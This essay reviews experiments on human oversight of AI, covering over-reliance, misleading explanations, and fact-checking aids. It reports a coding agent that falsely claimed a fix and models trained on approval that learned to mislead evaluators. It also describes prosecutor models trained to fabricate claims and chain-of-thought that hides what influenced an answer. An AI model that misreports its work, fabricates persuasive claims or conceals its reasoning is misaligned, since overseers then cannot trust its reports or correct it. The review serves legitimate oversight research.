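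They also used explanations that always exposed the AI's errors. A coding agent that mistakes a failed fix for a successful one will give an explanation that doesn't reveal the error. Vasconcelos has acknowledged that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task, and said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), "Maybe we need to build some."

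Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can improve decisions only if it helps people verify the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes this, because an explanation can also be useful if it tends to differ between right and wrong answers. For example, a reviewer might learn that an AI's explanations become vaguer when it is wrong. A vague explanation wouldn't prove that a particular answer is wrong, but it would be a reason to check that answer more closely.

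*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources make an answer easier to check, whereas a fluent explanation may only make it look more authoritative. The cost-benefit theory predicts better decisions when an answer is easier to check, but not when it only looks more authoritative.

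A choice that makes sense for one person may be bad for a group. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who can solve a problem alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it, which takes effort. The paper defines collective over-reliance as a population giving up verifying answers and accepting them instead. Each person who stops checking saves some effort, but if everyone stops, nobody will notice when the AI gets worse.

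### Decisions with several plausible answers

Many real decisions are hard because several answers seem plausible, unlike a large maze, which takes effort to solve but has one clear solution that anyone can confirm. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied this kind of decision with 200 people, who read short biographies and matched each to one of five professions. All of them saw an AI's suggestion, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced that suggestion.

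The researchers concentrated on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. They measured how hard each one was from the answers of people who had no AI help:

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

Here *a* is the share of people who gave the most popular answer. The difficulty ranged from 0, when everyone agreed, to 1, when people split evenly among the five professions (*a* = 0.2).

On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have made people accept more wrong suggestions. The highlights' effect on agreement with the AI changed by a statistically significant amount as difficulty rose, but their effect on accuracy did not. When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, none of the differences between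 seeing the highlights and seeing only the suggestion was significant. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that explanations help with hard judgments, but only weak evidence that they do harm.

The mazes gave a different result because an explanation makes checking easier only for people who have something to check it against. Anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. But if an AI highlights the word "patients" to show why it thinks somebody is a physician, a reader who can't decide whether that person is a physician or a psychologist learns very little.

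On these biographies, where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with AI help chose the wrong profession more often than people without it at every level of difficulty, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. They followed wrong suggestions much more readily when the biography was hard. Reasoning by Bayes' rule would produce the same pattern, since an AI's answer should change the decision more often for someone who was unsure to begin with. About 74% of the suggestions that participants saw were right, so following the AI may have helped them overall. The researchers analysed only the wrong suggestions, so they can't say whether it did.

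### Trust that doesn't follow the record

If reliance is a sound inference from an AI's record, people should rely on the AI less after it has made mistakes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* by asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The participants thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the rest. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

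Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. This suggests that a few good answers don't make reviewers careless. But it also counts against the view that people track an AI's reliability, since a reviewer who had noticed three errors in a row should have become more suspicious.

Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have judged each figure on its merits, or may have arrived with firm opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change. The second explanation has some support. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but more than half of the last seven figures were wrong, which gave them an advantage. If the AI had usually been right, their tendency to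 reject correct figures would have reduced their accuracy more.

The experiment also required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, as people do when they adopt a stricter criterion for responding. This fits the cost-benefit theory. It also points to a risk in designing review processes, because a form that requires a written justification only when the reviewer objects makes approval the easier choice.

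The accuracy bonus had no clear effect, unlike in the maze experiments. It was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate 10% of participants, so many may have thought it out of reach. But they may also have been trying as hard as they could. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the task's rules, even though those rules were on the screen the whole time. Better pay can make people check more carefully, but it can't help them apply a rule they have misunderstood.

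### Plain and persuasive explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* predicted that more persuasive writing would sway more readers, as one would expect if fluent writing sways people. Its 320 participants used a table of facts to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

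People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The increase was smaller and only marginally significant for persuasive explanations. It tapered off for extremely persuasive ones, apparently because people noticed that the language was exaggerated and manipulative.

This is evidence against the idea that people are easily swayed by rhetoric, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because most AI systems explain themselves in a neutral tone, and the neutral version was the one that increased reliance. In an exploratory analysis, much of that increase was in reliance on wrong predictions.

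The unchanged overall accuracy is only weak evidence that the explanations were harmless, because average accuracy can change little even when reliance changes. With an AI that was right 70% of the time, following both its right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often would have raised people's accuracy by only two points, which the experiment could easily have missed. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right. Overseers seldom get such quick feedback, so they have less chance to discover that an explanation has misled them.

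### People and a chatbot together

If people used AI help sensibly, a person and an AI working together should do better than either alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that such pairs did. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems in ways that will still work when the systems are more capable than their supervisors. The team studied it with the models of the time by choosing tasks on which the model did better than ordinary people but worse than experts.

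One task consisted of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. The other consisted of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit, so nobody could read the whole story. Participants could question a chatbot however they liked before answering.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
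| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants described careful ways of questioning the chatbot. On the exam questions, some asked for individual facts and definitions before asking the full question, and one said this kept them from being primed to believe false answers. Others asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions. On the stories, they asked for quotations, then searched the text for them.

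But the experiment was small, with five participants per task, and the team left out the best one from each because that person scored higher alone than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the chatbot. On the exam questions, using the chatbot made them too confident, raising their average confidence from 54% to 80% when they were right 75% of the time with it. Bowman and colleagues did not think the method was reliable enough for high-stakes use.

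### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and did best when they sent none. The gap was wider in a replication with a stronger model, at 3.6 messages and 5.8. If the gains on these questions had come from cross-examining the chatbot, longer conversations should have produced better answers, so the gains have a less impressive explanation.

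Longer conversations may not have caused the errors, since people probably asked more about harder questions. But the pattern suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers on the others.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose that people knew some of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest. To score 57.2% alone, they must have known about 43%. If they answered those themselves and accepted the chatbot's answer on the other 57%, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score

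0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The actual score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the chatbot probably did worse on questions people didn't know, and people are seldom as certain of what they know as the example assumes. But the example shows that people could have gained this much without finding a flaw in an argument.

This is an excellent strategy for answering exam questions, and it supports the view that people rely on AI sensibly. But it becomes less useful for oversight as the AI improves, because people correct the AI only where they already know the answer, and a better model will get most of those questions right too. In the same calculation, people would add only about two percentage points to the accuracy of a model that was right 95% of the time. They would miss all the remaining errors, because those would be on questions where they deferred to the model. An overseer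 who follows this strategy cannot tell whether a model is right about difficult questions or only convincing.

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people specialised questions with two options each and let them talk to a language model. The people knew few of the answers themselves. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who had talked to it freely were right only 69%. In every hundred questions, they must have rejected about six more right answers than wrong ones. They would have scored higher by accepting every answer, although doing so would not have counted as oversight.

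The reanalysis doesn't explain the results on the stories, where the length of the conversation was unrelated to accuracy and people who hadn't read a story could hardly have known the answers already. But they had the text and could quickly check a quotation. As in the large mazes, people seem to have gained most from the AI when it pointed them to something they could confirm themselves.

### Witnesses and overseers compared

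The argument for relying on AI is much stronger for an overseer than for witness B in the robbery example, because an AI's answer is usually right, while a composite is usually a poor likeness. An overseer who doubts the AI's answer can also often check the original.

Still, the point of consulting either is to get a second, separate judgment. In the example with answers A and B, the reviewer's initial doubt about A was the only new information. After a rational update, the reviewer reports that A is probably right, and whoever asked for the review never learns of the doubt.

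The overseer's great advantage is access to the original, but how much this helps also depends on where they look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment that recorded more than 50 hours of work by 29 professional developers, who reviewed computer programs with or without a review already written by a language model. Developers who started from the AI's review could read the whole program, but they tended to concentrate on the parts the review mentioned, and they agreed with most of the problems it raised. They found more minor problems than developers who worked without it, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

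## Convincing accounts that are false, including an AI's account of itself

Whether people should rely on AI depends on whether they can tell a true account from one that is only plausible. The way developers train AI systems may make the two harder to tell apart.

### False labels and false explanations

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 people in the United States. The study came from the same MIT laboratory as the experiments on AI and false memories. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise the rating. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason, which the language model GPT-3 had written by completing the words "This is true because" or "This is false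 because". Some verdicts were deliberately wrong, and for those GPT-3 had argued for the wrong conclusion.

The researchers estimated that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation moved belief by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions. About 70% of the total shift therefore came from the verdict. The verdict's effect could be anchoring, or ordinary deference to a source that people had little reason to distrust.

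The researchers also found that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. False explanations aren't necessarily more persuasive, though, because the comparison measured how far each rating moved in either direction, and someone who already leans towards the truth has less room to move when an honest explanation confirms it. The researchers had also not planned this comparison in advance.

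Some of the false explanations were also logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow even if everything in the explanation were true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less after an invalid explanation than after a valid one, which is about as much as a false explanation raised belief on average. For true headlines, which the false explanations argued against, there was no sign that invalid explanations were less effective. Belief was 0.31 points lower after an invalid explanation than after a valid one, but this difference could be due to chance.

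Readers therefore seem to notice only some of the time that a reason doesn't support its conclusion. Being able to notice this doesn't help them detect a valid argument that starts from a false premise. The coding agent made such an argument when it claimed to have fixed the missing database tables. The errors would have stopped if its code had really created the tables.

People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting false explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation of it.

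Overseers usually have more information than these participants, whose task gave them no evidence to compare with the explanation. The researchers also picked the most relevant of several explanations for each headline. The experiment therefore shows how much a well-chosen false explanation can sway people's judgments, but it provides little evidence of how often an AI system would produce one on its own.

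### Well-written explanations that don't help

Developers often judge AI-written explanations by whether they are clear, coherent and plausible. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations that score well on these measures also improve decisions. A statistical model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and a language model explained each forecast in a few bullet points. In the team's earlier work, similar explanations had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for quality. The readers were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results only suggest how people might respond.

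Across five tasks and 2,730 judgments, the explanations never significantly improved the readers' accuracy. In one task, the readers guessed how far off a forecast was. They were right 45% of the time with no explanation, 48% with the correct explanation and 46% with an explanation of a different week's forecast.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text makes readers more confident, whatever it says, but their evidence is thin. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.95 with the correct explanation and 3.90 with the explanation for a different week. The increase from 3.81 to 3.90 fell just short of statistical significance.

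The effect was larger in the task closest to oversight, in which readers had to flag unreliable forecasts. The researchers had corrupted some of the data behind the forecasts, making recent electricity use look too low in winter and too high in summer. Readers flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts when they were shown no explanation and 15% when they were shown one. The explanations correctly described how the forecasting model had used the corrupted figures, but presented those figures as if they made sense. An explanation can therefore mislead readers even when it accurately describes the system.

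The readers also flagged fewer of the sound forecasts, 1.7% compared with 5%. When both rates are put into the signal detection formulas, sensitivity hardly changes (*d′* falls from 1.12 to 1.09), but the criterion rises from 1.08 to 1.58. The explanations made the readers more reluctant to object but hardly affected their ability to tell sound forecasts from corrupted ones. The evaluators at MIT Solve may have reacted similarly when written reasons made them less willing to overrule the AI. If so, asking reviewers to object on weaker grounds might undo more of the harm than teaching them to read explanations more closely.

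In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had only three people rate answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward long, dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. The last round included questions about things that didn't exist. When asked about changes in a fictitious UNESCO charter on AI education, Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected.

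All three evaluators were on the research team and knew the experiment's purpose, which should have made them more alert than most readers. But nobody compared long and short versions of the same answer, so the evaluators may have been responding to something else that long answers had in common.

### How training can reward persuasion

Developers partly train chatbots on people's opinions of their answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. This can make the model more persuasive even if nobody intends it to, because evaluators approve some wrong answers and reject some right ones. The share of answers they approve is

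approval = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *p* is the share of answers that are right, *a* is the share of right answers that evaluators approve, and *b* is the share of wrong answers that they approve.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators approve 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 55% of its answers overall. Training could raise this to 65% by making the model right 83% of the time. It could also leave the model right half the time and make its wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve 60% of them. Training tends to produce whichever change is easier, and on questions too hard for the model, that is likely to be the second. Developers who look only at the approval rate can't tell which has happened.

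Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of this idea with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train one model that answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another that wrote short programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. The 35 freelancers who judged the story answers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

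The team trained the story model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

| | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
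| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

On the programming task, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But those programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test an evaluator tried. The story model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and its invented evidence more convincing.

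### A dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results. They found that during training it cut the stories so short that, in roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it had no way of checking the answers. The first model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could learn little else besides how to sound convincing.

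The critics repeated the story training that used the general reward model, but gave both models the full text. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even with the shortened stories, they didn't see the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so that pattern may also have depended on the older model or the wording of its instructions.

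Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design, since human evaluators often can't read everything either. Chandna's team replies that the original paper never mentioned it. Chandna's team didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators or retrain the models in the other two settings. They did find that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

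People did misjudge the trained models' outputs more often, but the criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. The results better support the narrower conclusion that training on approval can teach a model to persuade when neither it nor its grader has access to the truth. This is reassuring for questions that a model can answer from a text in front of it, but less so for work at the limit of its abilities, graded by people with little time. The critics accept that the incentive to mislead is real, and note that training on users' feedback has had this effect in commercial products.

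*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found similar side effects. RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested what happens when training rewards persuasion directly. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The reward depended almost entirely on how much the prosecutor raised an AI juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so another AI model could count the claims the prosecutor invented.

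Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutors invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after it. The juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10%. The smaller prosecutor raised this by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The trained models also invented more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

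Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't depend on whether a method was honest. The most successful remedies combined instructions about acceptable methods with penalties for dishonest ones. Such penalties require someone to recognise the dishonesty, and the complete evidence list made that unusually easy here. The juror was also an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have believed the fabrications.

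The researchers also asked the prosecutor models whether invented claims were true. The more training a model had, the worse it was at recognising the same claims as false. Asking a model to confirm its own claims may therefore be a poor check, even if the model isn't knowingly deceiving anyone.

### An AI's account of its own reasoning

An overseer who doubts a coding agent's report can check the log, but there is no comparable record of why a model chose one answer over another. Many models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before answering, and overseers can easily mistake it for such a record. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it mentions what influenced the answer.

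Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual test:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

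The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which Young reviews, the rate was only 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

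The higher figures are not good evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its 2025 rate. Young suggests this is partly because the new hints were more explicit and the scoring accepted more kinds of acknowledgment.

The scoring method can matter as much as the choice of model. Young scored the same answers in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three AI judges.

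| What the hint told the model | Faithful, by Claude's judgment | Faithful, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favoured this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data listed it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key listed it | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models were either fairly poor or almost perfect at acknowledging the influence of a professor's expert opinion, depending on how acknowledgment was measured. A likely reason is that a model can mention the professor without indicating that it is deferring to the professor's opinion, which an overseer needs to know.

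*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) applies this stricter standard to 15 models, counting reasoning as faithful only if it states an intention to tailor the answer to someone's preference. Models stated this intention less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was explicit, and less often when the preference appeared in a tool's output than when it appeared in the user's message. The second result is a particular problem for people overseeing agents, because agents get much of their information through tools.

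The hint test has two weaknesses. Some models may have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case not mentioning it was honest. The test also covers only influences that the researchers planted. It can show that a model often leaves influences out, but an overseer can't use it to find what is missing from a particular piece of reasoning.

### What the final answer leaves out

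An overseer who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and nowhere in 11.8%. So about 88% of the reasoning passages acknowledged the hint, compared with about 33% of the final answers.

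Access to the reasoning is therefore valuable, but training can reduce its value. Young reports that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that even incomplete reasoning can help people catch bad behaviour. An overseer has good reason to investigate if a model's reasoning mentions a leaked answer key, but learns much less if it mentions nothing suspicious.

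### Translating internal activity into text

Some researchers try to avoid relying on the model's own account by studying its internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A translation tool, often another language model, describes in words what these numbers seem to represent. In principle, this could reveal that a hint influenced an answer even if the model's written reasoning never mentions it.

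Such a translation is itself a reconstruction. The tool may write a fluent, plausible description by guessing from the topic while extracting little from the numbers. Researchers can check for this by training a model to keep a secret that never appears in its text, then seeing whether the tool's description reveals it. They can also try to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone, which should work badly if the description leaves out too much. Or they can alter the internal activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

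Success with planted secrets may not carry over to ordinary errors. Wen and colleagues tested a *probe*, a simpler tool that reads a model's internal activity and gives a score instead of a description. Such probes could detect flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but the probe did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF-trained model.

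A translation tool doesn't have to be fully reliable to be useful in a monitor that only flags cases for closer review. A false alarm then wastes some time, and other safeguards may catch what the monitor misses.

A translation can look like direct access to what the model was thinking, so an overseer may trust it more than the model's own explanation, whether or not it is more accurate. To measure this, an experiment would need to give some reviewers correct translations, others incorrect ones and others none, then compare how many of the model's errors each group caught.

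## What to show the overseer: evidence, verdicts or competing arguments

An AI system that has looked into a question can give an overseer its conclusion, its reasons, or only the material it found. People often can't tell a sound explanation from a convincing false one, so it may be safer to show them only the material. Another option is to show two opposing explanations, so that each exposes the other's weaknesses. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on fact-checking and hard questions with known answers.

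### Ten ways of checking a fact

The most detailed comparison is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

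The team also built an AI fact-checker, which worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for material on each claim.
3. It picked out the most relevant quotes, copied word for word.
4. It explained whether the quotes supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The system ran these steps 50 times for each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence score was the share of usable attempts that reached that verdict.

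The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. Members of the public who researched the sentences online without its help were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several such people was right 80.6% of the time.

The AI was much less reliable when its attempts disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. An overseer can add the most in these cases, so Jain and colleagues used them to compare kinds of help.

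The experiment had ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no AI help. Eight groups saw different selections from the AI's search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Everyone could do their own research, and everyone with AI help saw warnings that it might mislead them.

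The table shows how often individual people were right on the 280 sentences.

| What people saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
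| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

The paper gives the unaided score as 69.3% in one caption but as 67.3% in its statistical results, and the breakdown also fits 67.3%. The figure of about 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.

Search results with quotes, a form of evidence-only assistance, were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped people where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more where the AI was right but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points where it was wrong, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Verdicts with confidence scores also caused over-reliance, even without reasoning.

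We can apply the signal detection formulas to both kinds of help if we count disagreeing with the AI's verdict as rejecting its work. Quotes mostly helped people tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, raising sensitivity from 0.85 to 1.18 and the criterion only from 0.13 to 0.23. Reasoning and verdicts mostly made people less willing to disagree, raising the criterion to 0.60 and sensitivity only to 0.95.

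If people responded at the same rates to a more accurate AI, showing them quotes with reasoning and verdicts would produce higher overall accuracy than showing evidence alone, provided the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But reviewers would catch only about 45 of every 100 errors, compared with 64 when they saw only the evidence. Evidence alone would therefore be better for someone whose main job is to find errors, however accurate the AI is.

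Jain and colleagues also tried to encourage greater effort by offering a bonus equal to people's hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them, although a bonus had made people accept fewer wrong suggestions in the maze experiments. Every form of AI help also made people slower.

Evidence-only assistance may have looked harmless partly because the AI's quotes were often sound even when its verdict was wrong. The researchers sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by whether its quotes were good, and an AI can find the right passage and then misread it. If the AI had searched badly, its quotes might have misled people too.

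### Evidence beside a verdict

An earlier, smaller experiment with an older model showed the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were false. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia passages, while others saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which had read the same passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

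| What people saw | Correct where ChatGPT was right | Correct where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were about equally accurate overall with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. Judged only on speed and average accuracy, explanations look better, but reviewers who use them catch about a third of ChatGPT's errors, compared with about half for those who use passages.

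Showing people both the explanation and the passages, so that they can check one against the other, may not prevent over-reliance. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both did not do detectably better than people who had only the explanation, and they scored 11 points lower than people who had only the passages. With 16 people per group, the 11-point gap could be due to chance. But DeepMind's experiment points the same way, because the people who over-relied on the AI's reasoning and verdicts also had its quotes on the screen.

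Links to sources are a weaker form of evidence because the reader has to open them. In the experiment on sources and inconsistencies mentioned earlier, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, and half the answers were wrong. The answers appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

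| What came with the AI's answer | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

People did badly where the AI was wrong partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The experiment also had no group without AI answers, so it can't show over-reliance in the strict sense. But it does show that links helped people whether the AI was right or wrong, while explanations made people agree with the AI more in both cases. When an explanation appeared beside the links, most of the links' benefit disappeared when the AI was wrong.

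The links might have helped more if people had used them, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People were right 60.1% of the time when they opened a link and 49.2% when they didn't, although those who opened links may have been more careful anyway. Some participants said that just having links made an answer seem more credible. Showing the relevant quote on the screen, as Jain and colleagues did, lets people read it without opening a link.

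Kim and colleagues also found that some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to the explanation about South America, more than two-thirds of the continent's people lived in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People gave the right answer 30.3% of the time after a contradictory explanation and 16.7% after a consistent one. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so those questions may have been easier. Even if the contradictions did help, most people who saw them still accepted the wrong answer. Overseers also can't count on such clues, because training on human approval made a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent in experiments by Wen and colleagues.

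### Passages, whole documents and explanations

Overseers often have to check an AI's work against a document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied this with 162 people. An AI had extracted facts from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One group checked the answers against the full article, another checked them against the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

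| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with explanations caught far fewer of the errors. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the acceptance and accuracy figures imply that sensitivity was almost the same in all three groups, at 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. They also imply a criterion of 0.35 with the full article, 0.07 with the paragraphs and 1.15 with the explanation. As in DeepMind's experiment, the AI's explanation mainly made people more reluctant to object.

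The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that explanations do in practice. People who saw the explanation could not open the article, so they had nothing to check it against. The researchers had also told them that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Although that AI sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, the researchers had instructed it to justify every answer, so people who trusted it were relying on a check that hadn't taken place.

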